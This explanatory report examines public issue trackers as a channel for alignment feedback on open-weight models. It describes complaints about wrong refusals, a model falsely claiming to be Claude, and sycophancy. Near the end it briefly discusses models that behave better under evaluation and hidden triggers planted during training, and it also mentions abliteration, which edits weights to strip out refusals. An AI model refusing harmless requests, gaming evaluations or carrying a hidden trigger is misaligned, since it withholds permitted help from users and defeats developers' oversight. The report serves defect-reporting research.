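# Public issue trackers as a source of alignment feedback for open-weight model developers

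## How a defect in an open-weight model gets reported

An open-weight model is an AI model whose trained parameters, or weights, anyone can download and run, even if the developer does not publish the training data and code. Examples include the language models Llama from Meta, Qwen from Alibaba, gpt-oss from OpenAI and those of the Chinese company DeepSeek. People who find a fault in one often report it on a public issue tracker, a repository's list of numbered reports, which the maintainers can answer, label and close. Programmers have used such lists to repair ordinary software for decades. A model that flatters its users or refuses harmless requests is harder to repair this way, because no file in the repository sets out the model's behaviour in a form that a person could read and correct.

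### What a developer releases and who runs it

An open-weight release is a folder of files. Ma's *Duplicate from deepseek-ai/DeepSeek-V3*, a copy of one such folder, holds the weights in 163 files, along with a configuration file, sample code for running the model, two licences and a README. Hugging Face, whose website is the largest host of such models, displays the README on the model's page as the model card, the developer's description of the model and its limits. A model meant for conversation also needs a chat template, the fixed text and special tokens that turn a conversation into the kind of input the model saw in training. A programmer can read and edit everything in the folder except the weights, which are billions of numbers.

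Other people then run the model. OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) presents two models that are available under a permissive licence and were "Developed with feedback from the open-source community". The Hugging Face page for the smaller one gives start-up commands for several programs that run models, including vLLM and SGLang. Users who lack the hardware can pay an inference provider, a company that runs other developers' open-weight models and sells access to them. Others quantize the weights (store them at lower numerical precision to save memory) and upload the result as a new model page.

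The developer sees almost none of this use. A company that serves a model only through its own website can monitor conversations for problems. Casper, O'Brien and colleagues (2026), in *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management*, point out that open-weight models generally allow no such central monitoring, and that even their spread is hard to track. They compare two OpenAI releases. After outside evaluators found the April 2025 update to GPT-4o excessively sycophantic, OpenAI restored the previous version. People download gpt-oss-120b more than 3 million times a month, and OpenAI can't withdraw it in the same way because nobody can recall the copies.

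Some developers can see some of their models' defects through their own products. Meta built its assistant, Meta AI, on Llama 3, and Meta (2024) says that it reviews users' ratings of the assistant's answers and uses them in further training. But the assistant runs with Meta's own filters and instructions, so a defect that occurs only in the bare weights, or only in someone's quantized copy, may never appear in it. Meta depends on people outside the company to report those defects.

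### Where the reports land

| Place | Who can close or remove a report | Will the developer's staff see it? |
|---|---|---|
| Developer's GitHub repository | The developer | Yes, if anyone watches the tracker |
| Discussion tab of the developer's Hugging Face page | The developer | Yes, if anyone watches the tab |
| Discussion tab of a quantized or retrained copy | Whoever uploaded the copy | Only by chance |
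| Tracker or forum of inference software | That project's maintainers | Only if someone passes it on |
| Inference provider's support forum | The provider | Only if someone passes it on |
| Developer's own forum | The developer | Yes, if anyone reads it |
| Reddit and Discord | Volunteer moderators, or whoever owns the server | Only if staff read there |

Developers have considerable control over the feedback shown on their own pages. The owner of a GitHub repository can turn off issues and, since February 2026, pull requests (proposed edits that a maintainer can accept), as GitHub's *New repository settings for configuring pull request access* (2026) explains. Hugging Face's *Pull requests and Discussions* says that the owner of a model page can disable the tab, retitle or lock a thread, and permanently hide a comment. An empty tracker is therefore weak evidence that a model has no defects.

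*On the Suitability of Hugging Face Hub for Empirical Studies* (Ait, Cánovas Izquierdo and Cabot, 2023) dates the newer Hugging Face tab to May 2022. The company intended it partly for feedback on model behaviour from the start. Hugging Face's *Introducing Pull Requests and Discussions* lists flagging "concerning generations" of a demo and suggesting better disclosure of bias in model cards among the intended uses. Users can also click a button to report a whole repository. According to Hugging Face's *Moderation*, this opens a public discussion under one of four reasons: ethical issue, legal issue, not working, or other. None of these fits well when a model works but deceives its user.

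Hugging Face doesn't strictly separate discussions from proposed edits, so everything arrives in one list. The list for DeepSeek-V3 contains eight proposals titled "Update README.md", some uploaded photographs, several error messages and a question about running the model in other software. It also contains a thread called "DeepSeek R1 answer ChatGPT ??" and another that collects users' "Bad Cases". Anyone looking for complaints about the model's behaviour has to pick them out by hand.

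Many reports never reach the developer's pages because users post them on whatever site they are already using. In *tool_choice*, paolovic reported a crash of GLM-5.2 on the page of a third party's quantized copy, although the problem arose in vLLM. The thread *What is the correct chat template when serving gemma4?*, on vLLM's forum, begins with a user reporting that Google's Gemma 4 had stopped reasoning during tool calls under the officially recommended template. Customers of the provider Groq wrote in *GPT-OSS is currently broken* that OpenAI's model was adding repetitive text to its tool calls. Groq's staff investigated and announced a fix in the same thread, without OpenAI's involvement.

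### Four kinds of defect

Whether OpenAI needed to know about the fault depends on what kind it was. A code bug is a fault that a developer can find in source code and fix by editing it. For example, DeepSeek shipped DeepSeek-V3 with a small script for converting the weights from one numerical format to another. When the script needed a correction, DeepSeek copied the corrected file over from its GitHub repository and left the weights unchanged.

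A serving defect is a fault in how someone runs a model (the chat template, the sampling settings, the quantization or the inference software) that makes sound weights behave badly. For example, gpt-oss sorts its output into channels, and the one called "commentary" is for tool calls. A user on Hugging Face noticed that the default template offered this channel even when a request included no tools, and removed it in those cases. The score on one set of simple Python tasks rose from 1.8% to 36.6% with the same weights. Only one score fell, from 99.9% to 93.8%, on a test that rewards the model for *not* attempting a call, so a model that silently fails does very well on it. Like a code bug, this fault can be fixed by editing a line, but users see no error message and the model just seems stupid to them.

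A behavioural defect is output that departs from what the developer documents, or from what a user can reasonably expect, even though the software runs. In a Hugging Face thread about gpt-oss-120b, a user found its Arabic and Persian translations worse than those of much smaller models. Someone replied that, according to the release blog, OpenAI had trained the model mostly on English. The poor translations may therefore not count as a defect, since users could have expected them. The reply does not account for the next complaint, from a user who asked in English for an answer in German and got pages of broken words, apologies and restarts. This is a behavioural defect if the weights caused it, but a faulty setup could also have done so, and nobody in the thread checked.

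An alignment defect is a behavioural defect in which the model acts against its intended values or instructions, or is dishonest. Examples include sycophancy, deception, bias and wrong refusals. According to Meta, for instance, Llama 2 could refuse to answer "How do I kill a computer program?"

### A code bug from report to release

A proposed edit to gpt-oss on Hugging Face shows that reporting can go smoothly when the fault is in code. AI agents often work in a loop in which the model generates a tool request, and the program runs the tool and sends the whole conversation back to the model. When a turn contains a tool request and no text, OpenAI's own interface returns a message whose text field is present but null. The chat template checked only that the field existed before searching it for forbidden markers, and searching a null value raises an error that stops the program.

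The report includes a short script that anyone can run to reproduce the crash. The script also leaves little to decide in triage, which means judging whether a report is valid, new and important, and who should deal with it, because the template clearly shouldn't crash on a message in OpenAI's own format. The edit changes two lines so that they test the field's value instead of its presence. To test the edit, the reporter rendered conversations with 49 different structures before and after the change. Every conversation that had worked before still produced a byte-for-byte identical prompt. The reporter also found a third line with the same mistake but left it alone, because changing it would have altered the prompts that some working conversations produce.

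Someone at OpenAI still has to accept the edit, after which every new download will include it. In the meantime, *GPT-OSS Improved Chat Template*, on a separate page, provides a repaired template that also fixes crashes caused by null values.

A related bug in the inference software llama.cpp was reported and fixed. To format a new message, the program rendered the conversation with and without it, then cut off the part the two renderings had in common. But the gpt-oss template closed the older messages with a longer marker in one rendering than in the other, so the program cut in the wrong place and removed the first three characters of the new message's opening marker. llama.cpp's record of the change describes the bug and lists the issue it resolves, number 15417. The fix added twelve lines to one file, according to a llama.cpp mirror.

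### An alignment complaint through the same steps

Llama 2 came out in July 2023, and users soon complained that it refused too much. The Daily Dot described a "wave of discontent" and quoted a developer who wanted a model that "doesn't assume the user is trying to commit a crime". A user reporting this kind of defect can show the prompt and the model's answer, but has no faulty line of code to quote and no error message to help locate the cause.

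Defects are difficult to reproduce because a language model normally chooses each next piece of text by a weighted random draw, so it may refuse a question once and answer it on the next attempt. The developer needs to know how often the model refuses, which one screenshot can't show. Meta had put the rate of false refusals at 0.05%. The post *Llama We Doing This Again?* called that figure "clearly very false", based on early public testing. The suspicion was reasonable, but people who look for refusals will find them at a far higher rate than people who ask ordinary questions. Without an agreed set of prompts, both sides could have been reporting their results honestly.

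Many alignment complaints stop at the next step, triage. Meta agreed that its model should not refuse the question about the computer program, which settled whether the refusal was a defect. By contrast, nobody identified themselves as working for DeepSeek in *This model's censorship is insane*, a thread smile1030 opened about a DeepSeek model's answer on the Chinese Communist Party. One participant attributed the slant to Chinese training data. Another posted answers from three Chinese models, found that they differed considerably, and concluded that each developer had made a design choice. Others told the complainers to go to Twitter. If the slant is intended, the user is objecting to the design, and a maintainer can close the report as "working as designed". *Gpt5 20b oss censorship and limits*, a post on OpenAI's forum about refusals to summarise scientific papers, seems to address this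 problem by arguing for a change of policy, on grounds such as fairness to researchers with small budgets.

The one part of Llama 2's problem that could be fixed by editing text was the default system prompt in Meta's sample code, a standing instruction placed before every conversation. Its broad appeals to caution made refusals more likely, and Meta removed it from the default settings after users complained. The rest of the problem was in the weights and required more training, for which Meta says it used examples of good responses to prompts that only sound dangerous. Testing is also different for such a change, because training can shift any answer the model gives, so a tester can't require identical output before and after. The test needs both harmless and harmful prompts, because a model that answers everything would pass a test of harmless prompts alone.

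The improved behaviour came with Llama 3 in April 2024, nine months after the first complaints. Meta said the new model was "significantly less likely" to refuse falsely but gave no figure. It credited "feedback from developers" without saying how it had received that feedback, though elsewhere it mentions GitHub as a source. Llama 3 was a separate model, so its release did not fix the false refusals for people who kept using Llama 2.

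Outsiders with enough money and skill can also retrain the weights. The search company Perplexity trained DeepSeek-R1 further to remove political censorship and released the result as *R1 1776*. It assembled a multilingual test of more than 1,000 examples to measure how often the model evaded questions. The retraining helps people who choose Perplexity's version, but it doesn't change DeepSeek's own weights.

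### Measuring the process

To learn what usually happens, beyond single cases like these, researchers turn to mining software repositories, the field that studies software development from the records of trackers, code histories and forums. Hugging Face's *Interact with Discussions and Pull Requests* documents a single command that fetches the threads of any model page. Castaño, Martínez-Fernández and Franch (2024), in *Lessons Learned from Mining the Hugging Face Repository*, gathered such records for more than 380,000 models. They also note that Hugging Face keeps no history of downloads. A researcher who wants to know how many people were using a model when the complaints came in must therefore have already been collecting the download counts.

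Researchers have a lot of reading to do after they collect the issues. *Why Does the LLM Stop Computing* (Yu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) started with all 5,302 issues on the official GitHub trackers of DeepSeek, Llama and Qwen. A keyword search reduced these to 2,176, a reading of titles and descriptions reduced them to 1,180, and a full review left 705 confirmed failures, each of which two people labelled independently. *Demystifying Issues, Causes and Solutions in LLM Open-Source Projects* (Cai, Liang and colleagues, 2024) used 994 closed issues from 15 projects. *When Models Meet Users* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2026) used 662 hand-labelled Hugging Face threads from 38 models. Only 60 of the 1,280 popular candidate models had the fifty threads the study required.

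These filters greatly affect which alignment complaints get counted. Yu and colleagues searched for words such as "error", "crash" and "unexpected". A complaint that the model agrees with everything may contain none of these words, so the search would exclude it before anyone read it. Liu and colleagues left out models whose discussions were mostly political or non-technical, such as R1 1776, which exists because of a dispute over censorship. Both decisions make sense for a study of engineering problems, but they partly explain a low count of alignment complaints in such a study.

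Four measures recur in this work, and each needs some care when the defect is one of behaviour:

- Report quality is how much of what a stranger needs to reproduce the fault the report contains: the exact model and version, the prompt, the settings, the output, and what the reporter expected instead. The Zurich script had all of it. The fullest kind of behavioural report, a documented argument that a model *systematically* violates its stated intent, goes by the name of flaw report.
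- Duplication is the share of reports that describe a defect someone has already reported. A second report of a crash adds little, whereas a second report of a random refusal is some evidence of how common it is.
- Time to response and repair runs from the opening of a report to the first answer from a maintainer, and from there to a fix. Trackers record when an issue closes, which for a code bug is usually close to the date of the fix. The repair of Llama 2's refusals came out as another model, so no closing date on Llama 2's tracker could have captured it.
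- Contributor dynamics covers who reports, how many of them come back, and whether the people who answer work for the developer or are other users making a guess.

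## What public reports about open-weight models contain

Few of the threads on a popular model's Hugging Face page are about how the model behaves. In the fullest count so far, Liu and colleagues read 662 threads and labelled every subject that came up in each. The most common label was "access permission", meaning permission to download the model, which they used 85 times. They used "generation quality" 53 times and "abnormal outputs" 22 times. Bias and content moderation together came up four times.

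There are only four cases, but they are the most direct evidence available of how often alignment complaints appear on these pages. It therefore matters how the cases were counted and which complaints the count could have missed.

### Counting the Hugging Face threads

Liu and colleagues started with the 30 most liked, 30 most downloaded and 30 trending models for each of 24 kinds of task. After discarding pages with too few threads and models outside their scope, they had 21 language models and 17 multimodal models, which also handle images, audio or video. The 38 models' pages held 4,250 threads, excluding proposed edits and system messages. They machine-translated the non-English threads, then dropped posts of fewer than ten words and threads that consisted only of images. That left 3,630 threads, 2,383 about language models and 1,247 about multimodal ones.

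The study drew 331 threads at random from each group. For a group as large as the language-model one, a share estimated from a sample of that size is usually within five percentage points of the true share. Equal samples make the groups easy to compare, but multimodal threads make up half of the combined sample and only a third of the population. Any estimate of an overall share therefore has to weight the two groups by their share of the population.

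Each thread has a label for every subject it raises, so if someone asks what hardware a model needs and then comments on its output, the thread gets two labels. The 662 threads have 781 labels in total. The paper's percentages are shares of these labels, so they slightly understate how common each subject is. For example, access permission makes up 17% of the labels on language-model threads but appears on 21% of those threads.

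Two annotators built up the list of labels as they read. After 200 threads, several complaints fitted none of their main categories, so they added one for reliability, which now contains bias and moderation, and went back over the threads they had already labelled. They labelled the other 462 independently, with a kappa of 0.87. Kappa measures agreement beyond chance, where 0 means no better than chance and 1 means perfect agreement. A value of 0.87 is high, but it covers all the labels together and rare ones barely affect it, so it offers little assurance about the four cases that matter here.

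Weighting each group by the number of threads behind it gives the following shares:

| Subject | Language-model threads (of 331) | Multimodal threads (of 331) | Weighted share of all threads |
|---|---|---|---|
| Access permission | 69 | 16 | 15.3% |
| Requests for a DOI (a permanent identifier for citing the model) | 42 | 5 | 8.8% |
| Deploying the model | 25 | 35 | 8.6% |
| Calling the model from code | 21 | 40 | 8.3% |
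| Generation quality | 7 | 46 | 6.2% |
| Abnormal outputs | 13 | 9 | 3.5% |
| Bias or moderation | 3 | 1 | 0.7% |

Most of the access requests concern Llama, because Meta makes people apply before they can download it. One applicant who was rejected without explanation suspected that the words "independent researcher" on the form were the reason. Rejected applicants don't have the weights, so they can't report defects in them.

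The generation quality figure also needs some care as a measure of behavioural defects, because 31 of the 53 cases come from a single image-editing model that a community member maintains. The label covers output that looks plausible but disappoints the user, sometimes because the model has made something up. Multimodal users complained, among other things, that faces changed too much or that skin looked like plastic. The label came up only seven times for language models, where the more common complaint was "abnormal outputs", such as garbled text and empty replies.

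### From four cases to an estimate

Two of the four threads on bias or moderation reported biased or unfair output. The other two objected to moderation that the users found too strict, such as the blocking of mildly sensitive material. Three were in the language-model sample and one was in the multimodal sample. Scaling each sample up to its group gives:

(3/331 × 2,383 + 1/331 × 1,247) ÷ 3,630 ≈ (21.6 + 3.8) ÷ 3,630 ≈ 0.7%

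So about 25 of the 3,630 threads would concern bias or moderation. The sample was designed for a five-point margin, which is too wide to be useful for a share this small, so an interval suited to rare events is better. A standard 95% interval for a weighted count runs from roughly 0.2% to 1.9%, or about 7 to 68 threads. One more such thread in the language-model sample would have raised the estimate by 0.2 percentage points. The interval accounts only for random sampling error, not for mislabelled threads or those that never entered the sample.

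Mislabelling could have lowered the count of threads about dishonesty, because none of the 58 labels is for sycophancy or deception. A complaint that a model agreed with everything would probably have been labelled as generation quality or general feedback. But even if all seven language-model threads labelled as generation quality were about dishonesty, the count would rise only from 3 to 10 of 331, or 3%.

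The choice of denominator makes more difference. A developer who wants to know what goes wrong with the model's answers would exclude requests for a download or a DOI, since they don't report defects. Among language-model threads, the three labels that describe bad output (generation quality, abnormal outputs, and bias or moderation) occur 23 times. Bias or moderation accounts for 3 of the 23, or 13%, with an interval from about 3% to 34%. Alignment complaints are therefore rare on these pages partly because complaints of any kind about a language model's answers are rare.

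Users also tend to write in a neutral tone. Liu and colleagues marked a subject as liked or disliked only when the user said so outright, and they found 18 threads expressing liking and 17 expressing dislike in the whole sample. A developer who looked for angry threads as a sign of trouble would find very few.

### Failures on GitHub

Yu and colleagues counted only failures, so their figures are a better measure of what goes wrong than those of the Hugging Face study, which counts everything people write about. They confirmed 705 failures reported on the DeepSeek, Llama and Qwen trackers before late April 2025 and sorted them by what the user saw. The program crashed in 431 cases (61.1%). In 239 (33.9%) it ran but did the wrong thing, which the paper calls "incorrect functionality". It hung in 19 cases and was too slow in 16.

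Poor generations accounted for 225 of the 239. The most common problem was meaningless text (94), followed by repetition (46), mishandled special tokens (28), answers that break off early (19), ignored instructions (15) and failures to enter the model's reasoning mode (6). The paper's summary gives the share of poor generations as 33.9%, but that is the share for the wider group of 239. The 225 make up 31.9%. Adding the smaller group of 16 training anomalies gives 241 rather than 239, a discrepancy that changes nothing of substance.

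Among these subtypes, ignored instructions come closest to an alignment defect, and they make up 2.1% of the confirmed failures. Even that figure is generous, because the examples are answers in the wrong language and disregard for a requested format, which annoy people but don't suggest that the model has the wrong values. The paper discusses no subtype for bias, refusals or dishonesty. Yu and colleagues also traced more than half of the 239 to the user's software environment or settings.

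Qwen models accounted for 449 of the 705 failures, Llama for 170 and DeepSeek for 86, so the totals mostly reflect one developer's models. Llama users reported about four crashes for each case of wrong output, while DeepSeek users reported almost equal numbers of each. The overall split would be different if there had been fewer reports about Qwen.

Wrong output makes up a larger share of the failures reported for newer models. For Qwen, it rose from 20.8% in the original series to 40.1% in Qwen2.5. The two series had almost the same number of failures (245 and 247), so the number of wrong-output reports also roughly doubled, from about 51 to 99. For Llama, the share doubled from 14.0% in Llama 2 to 29.4% in Llama 3, but total failures fell by 68%. Those percentages fit a fall in wrong-output reports from 15 out of 107 to 10 out of 34. The share rose because reports of crashes fell faster.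 The share alone therefore doesn't show whether users are paying more attention to behaviour, so it helps to check the counts as well.

### Older counts

Two earlier studies also contain almost nothing on alignment, although neither was well placed to find it. Cai and colleagues randomly sampled 994 of about 14,500 closed GitHub issues that they collected in December 2023. Their largest category, "model issue" (24.55%), is a poor measure of defective models because the 15 projects are mostly applications and tools built around language models, such as the LangChain framework and Ollama, which runs models on a home computer. A few are model repositories, such as Dolly and unilm, but those two supplied only 59 of the 994 issues.

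The ten types of model issue include failures while a model is loading, running or training, updates that break a script, and trouble choosing a model. One user, for example, asked which model would suit a graphics card with 12 gigabytes of memory. None of the types is about what a model values or whether it tells the truth. Complaints about answers are a separate category, with 82 cases, or 8.25% of the issues. Of these, 35 were about poor-quality answers, such as rambling ones, and 28 were about wrong answers. The rest were blank replies and requests for other languages. Cai and colleagues recorded only the first problem in each issue, so they would not have recorded a remark about bias further down a thread about a crash.

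Discussions on the forums that Hugging Face runs separately from its model pages showed a similar pattern. Taraghi, Dorcelus and colleagues (2024), in *Deep Learning Model Reuse in the HuggingFace Community*, collected 11,175 discussions from July 2020 to June 2023 and coded 455 of them. They sorted users' difficulties into 17 categories, the largest of which was trouble with using and understanding models (14.38%). "Incomprehensible output" accounted for 6.92%, and no category covered bias or refusals. Most of the discussion period came before ChatGPT's release, and the most discussed model was BERT, which is mainly used to classify and search text. BERT doesn't hold conversations, so it can't refuse requests or flatter users. The study's figures therefore shouldn't be applied to present-day chat models, which can be misaligned in more ways.

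### What the filters leave out

The two main studies drop some kinds of complaint before anyone labels them. The Hugging Face study's most important exclusion was of pages dominated by political or non-technical argument, such as the page for Perplexity's R1 1776. That page had at least fifty threads, since it had already met the study's activity threshold. If fifty of them concerned bias or moderation, adding the page to the 3,630 threads would raise the estimate from 0.7% to about 2%. Fifty is a guess, and many of the threads may be arguments about China that contain no information about the model, but the estimate is still fragile because a single page could triple it.

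The rule about short posts can also exclude alignment complaints, since one like "This model is far too censored" is only six words long. This rule and one other removed 620 threads, about 15% of the total. For alignment complaints to reach a 5% share, the removed threads and the excluded pages would together have to contain about 165 more of them, and nobody has counted how many they contain. DeepSeek's own models stayed in the sample, and on their pages expressions of liking outnumbered those of dislike by eight to one, the best ratio of any developer, so anger about censorship evidently didn't dominate there.

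On GitHub, the keyword search was the most restrictive filter. Yu and colleagues searched titles and descriptions for 14 words: "error", "bug", "crash", "exception", "hang", "freeze", "slow", "fail", "failure", "fault", "invalid", "incorrect", "problem" and "unexpected". Some of these are general enough to match a complaint about a model's behaviour, but none is specific to bias, refusals or dishonesty.

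In smile1030's thread, "This model's censorship is insane", one participant claimed that models refuse to criticise Islam in English but readily do so in Arabic or Hebrew, which a developer could test. In "The censorship was so excessive that it led to a refusal", xldistance complained that a model would not answer harmless questions, such as one in Chinese about why planned economies innovate so little. Another user in that thread said they had to "literally beg it to code anything". Neither title contains any of the 14 search words, so the search, which also covered the text of each issue, would find these threads only if their text happened to include a word such as "problem".

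The search finds crash reports more reliably than reports of slanted answers. When a program fails, users usually paste in the log, which is likely to contain "error" or "exception" whatever language they write in. All 14 search words are English, while many users of Qwen and DeepSeek write in Chinese. A Chinese crash report will often match because of its log, but a report of a slanted answer has no log to supply an English search word.

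The search excluded 3,126 of the 5,302 issues, and nobody read them afterwards. If one in fifty concerned bias, refusals or dishonesty, there would be about 60 such issues, four times the number of issues about ignored instructions in the final count. In later stages, the researchers removed linked duplicates and kept an issue only when they could confirm a definite failure. A missing library is easy to confirm, but people may argue for weeks over whether an answer about history is slanted without establishing that the model failed.

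### Threads on recent models

Unfiltered lists of threads offer a rough check. On the Hugging Face page of Kimi K2.5, a model that the Chinese company Moonshot released in 2026, 11 of the 46 most recent open entries only add benchmark scores. Most of the others are about files, hardware, speed or supported software. Two users report that the model formats its tool calls incorrectly or that the software doesn't recognise them, which could be a serving defect. One thread is titled "hi, who are you? -> I am Claude." Claude is Anthropic's model, so the answer is false, whether or not it is dishonest.

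The false identity came up more than once. In *返回的内容为claude的思考过程的数据格式* ("The returned content is in the data format of Claude's thinking process"), a reply links to another Kimi K2.5 thread and adds that the model "keeps saying it's Claude". A developer could act on this kind of report because anyone can repeat the question and the right answer is a matter of fact.

An older list on the Hugging Face page of DeepSeek-V3-0324 has 48 open entries. Eight are uploads, mostly of people's own pictures and screenshots, and several more are stray edits to the README. Only one title clearly describes faulty behaviour, a "tendency to hallucinate user input". Someone also asks the maintainers to close every discussion without academic or technical content, which could easily include complaints about values.

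Only one of the 94 entries in the two lists, the false identity, is a plausible alignment defect. That is about 1%, close to the estimate from the labelled threads. The filters probably lower the published shares, but alignment complaints are scarce on these two pages even without filtering. However, the lists show only open entries. The numbering on the Kimi page runs from 55 to 118, with 18 entries missing, and 15 are missing from the DeepSeek list. Maintainers may have accepted useful edits or removed spam, but they may also have closed complaints.

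DeepSeek's GitHub tracker contains a different mix of reports. Among ten open issues on DeepSeek-V3, one in Chinese argues that the model treats modern science as the default authority on questions of traditional knowledge. Another reports that the model failed to follow instructions and ended up in a formatting loop. Two are the same complaint, in Arabic, about a real private key that appears in teaching examples. The rest include a warning about a fake DeepSeek website, a question about rate limits and a request for help from someone who accidentally deleted an important conversation. These last users seem to be customers of DeepSeek's chat service who mistook the model's repository for a support channel. Ten issues are too few for a meaningful percentage, but they suggest that people who use a model through the developer's own app bring complaints about its answers to a tracker where researchers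 expect to find faults in code.

Size may be one reason fewer such complaints come from people who run the weights themselves. Several threads about Kimi K3, Moonshot's next major model, are from people who can't run it. AsThirtyThree, in *Do you planning to make distill versions*, asks for a model of 14 or 27 billion parameters "for poor users like me". The threads *Kimi K3 Air?* and *A great model for “a few people”* contain similar requests. In *Is moonshot AI team going to open source the full fp16 precision*, a user objects that Moonshot has published only a version with 4-bit weights, and someone suggests in reply that the company may have trained the model that way. tiantianaimax, in *众筹部署全量K3 有想法的铁子聊起来*, proposes crowdfunding a copy that everyone could use for free. The first person to reply calls this illegal fundraising and says that Moonshot's paid service would be more reliable.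 These threads are not a random sample, but like the access requests for Llama, they come from people who want to use the model and have not got far enough to find out how it behaves.

People who run models at home discuss refusals elsewhere, including on r/LocalLLaMA, a Reddit community for running open models on one's own hardware. Lee, Howison and colleagues (2026) studied this community in *Open AI in the Wild*. They gathered 52,518 posts from March 2023 to January 2025, used software to group them by topic, and closely read 134 posts and 2,270 comments, mostly from the busiest discussions. Members complained of "paternalistic" safety filters, and one compared a restricted model to "a dull knife that can't cut". The study is qualitative, so it doesn't measure how common this view is. The complaints are mainly about closed commercial models, and members see open weights as the way to avoid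 such filters.

Users have less need to report refusals to the developer when they can switch to a modified model that refuses less. Lee and colleagues found that members of the Reddit community favour "uncensored" versions, which other users have retrained to refuse less, for purposes that range from horror stories to erotic role-play. One tracker entry on the Kimi K2.5 page asks whether someone could "abliterate" the model, which means editing the weights so that it stops refusing. The writer has presumably met refusals, or expects to, but names no prompt and asks Moonshot for nothing. Members of the Reddit community did once address a developer's plans directly, in a wish list for a future version of Google's Gemma that included more languages, user-defined personas and looser content filters.

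## Which alignment defects users notice and report

Roughly one thread in a hundred on open-weight model pages complains about the model's values or honesty. This could be because models seldom misbehave, or because they often misbehave in ways that few users report. Examining what has to happen before a user reports a problem can help distinguish these explanations.

### From a defect to a report

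Somebody has to run the model, meet the defect, notice that something is wrong, blame the model and then take the trouble to file a report. The expected number of reports is therefore a product of five numbers:

expected reports = users × chance of meeting the defect × chance of noticing it × chance of blaming the model × chance of filing

The table compares two defects that each affect 1% of a model's 100,000 users. Each chance applies only to people who got past the previous step. All the numbers are invented.

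| | Crash | Subtle deception |
|---|---|---|
| Users who meet the defect | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Those who notice it | 1,000 (100%) | 100 (10%) |
| Those who then blame the model | 600 (60%) | 20 (20%) |
| Those who then file a report | 12 (2%) | 0.1 (0.5%) |

The crash gets 120 times as many reports as the deception, although the two defects are equally common. Users are 10 times as likely to notice the crash, 3 times as likely to blame the model once they notice it, and 4 times as likely to then file a report. The expected number of deception reports is 0.1, so the developer will probably receive none. If users act independently, the chance of at least one report is about 10%. The model would need a million users for the expected number to reach one.

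Repeated exposure makes users more likely to notice some defects. A user with a 10% chance of noticing each deception would have a 90% chance of noticing at least one of 22, if the chances were independent. That assumption is wrong for a user who lacks the knowledge to recognise the deception.

Surveys give some idea of how these steps work in practice, but not numbers for the formula. Kelley, Feldmann and colleagues (2026), in *Why and How People Check Generative AI Output for Mistakes*, surveyed 1,503 people in the United States and found that the public is well aware that generative AI makes mistakes. Many respondents said they check its output, for instance against other online sources. Users can catch a wrong date this way, but they can't look up whether a model is flattering them.

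People also tend to think of faults they can see in the output. Li, Bickersteth and colleagues (2026), in *What People See (and Miss) About Generative AI Risks*, gave some of their 960 American participants a task for a fictional chatbot and asked what could go wrong. Poor output came up in 27.8% of the answers and made-up facts in 26.7%. Participants rarely mentioned malicious use or how developers collect data. One wrote that AI is "non biased and fact based". Inexperience doesn't explain these gaps, since 93% of the participants used generative AI.

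Users who notice a fault may blame something other than the model, sometimes correctly. In *DeepSeek R1 is now censored* (2025), a customer of the search company Kagi, whose assistant offered DeepSeek-R1, complained that the model refused in May to answer a question it had answered in February. Another user, RoxyRoxyRoxy, tested the published weights with a question about Tiananmen Square, got an answer, and suspected the inference provider of adding a filter. The complaint went to Kagi, which was probably the right place for it, and not to DeepSeek.

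Reporting a problem takes effort even when a company asks for feedback. *Designing the Future of User Feedback for Generative AI* (Frik, Bernd and colleagues, 2026) examined 32 products that ask for feedback and found that their forms were hard to find, used unclear terms and offered users little in return. It also cites an analysis of ChatGPT's feedback buttons that concluded the design encourages quick comments on performance and discourages discussion among users. A public tracker allows discussion, but a user has to leave the program, find the right repository and open an account before posting.

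### Defects ranked by visibility

Alignment defects probably differ more in how likely users are to notice them than in any other factor that affects reporting, except how likely users are to encounter them. The table ranks eight kinds of defect from most to least visible to a single user. The ranking is a judgement, and a severe case of one kind can be easier to notice than a mild case of the kind ranked above it.

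| Defect | What one user can see | What else the user needs to recognise it |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong refusal | A harmless request and a refusal | Nothing |
| Language mixing | Words in a language nobody asked for | Nothing, if the program displays them |
| Political censorship | A refusal or a one-sided answer | Knowledge of the subject |
| False report of completed work | A statement that the work is done | A check of the work |
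| Sycophancy | Agreement or praise | An honest opinion for comparison |
| Bias across many users | One plausible answer | The answers other people got |
| Behaviour that changes under evaluation | Ordinary behaviour | The model's behaviour in tests |
| Hidden trigger | Ordinary behaviour | The trigger |

Public complaints about wrong refusals are easy to find. The forum post *Gpt5 20b oss censorship and limits* argues that OpenAI's restrictions on summaries go further than copyright protection requires. In smile1030's thread about a DeepSeek model, one commenter complained that gpt-oss was "utterly paranoid" and refused even jokes and rhetorical questions. thezvi's blog post *OpenAI's GPT-OSS Is Already Old News* collects users' reactions to the gpt-oss models and reports that many people found the safety mechanisms obtrusive. The post adds that open-weight models need proper configuration,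 which makes such reactions hard to judge.

The closest public example of language mixing is the garbled German answer from gpt-oss-120b. Anyone who reads such an answer will notice the fault. But a model may also switch languages in its reasoning, which many chat programs hide.

Political censorship can appear as a refusal, which is as visible as any other refusal, or as a slanted answer, which users may miss if they share the slant or don't know the subject. Users who notice it may still not report it usefully. In *Ethical issue(s)*, the user illucent used Hugging Face's reporting button to accuse a model's makers of a "Blatant lie about being unbiased" but included no prompt or answer, so the developer had nothing to test. Other users replied with insults and jokes, and one suggested that the complaint belonged on DeepSeek-R1's page.

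Users notice sycophancy more readily when it is strong. In *Sycophancy Through a Five-Level AI Response Validation Framework* (2026), participants judged answers that ranged from critical to extremely flattering. They recognised the more flattering answers as more sycophantic, and their quality ratings fell at the top two levels. But the answers they found warmest were in the middle of the range, where support was combined with some analysis. Users may therefore complain about a model that flatters them heavily but be happy with one that slightly favours their views.

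Some biases can't be seen in any single conversation. *Identifying Harm in Personalized, Generative AI Systems Requires User-Centered Auditing* (Cha, 2026) cites a study in which a GPT model was more likely to recommend *Black Panther* to users with names associated with Black people, and *Little Women* to those with names associated with women. Both are reasonable recommendations, so nobody who received one would have had reason to complain. People who run an open-weight model can test for this bias by repeating the same request many times with different names. This takes little effort, but only people who think to check for the bias will do it.

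User reports rarely reveal the last two kinds of defect. If a model behaves better when it appears to be under evaluation, its developer sees the better behaviour in tests while users see the worse behaviour in use, so neither sees the difference. A hidden trigger is a phrase or other input that switches on behaviour someone has trained into the model. Ordinary users almost never type the trigger, and the person who planted it won't file a report. Experts have to search deliberately to find these defects.

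### Developers' concerns and recorded incidents

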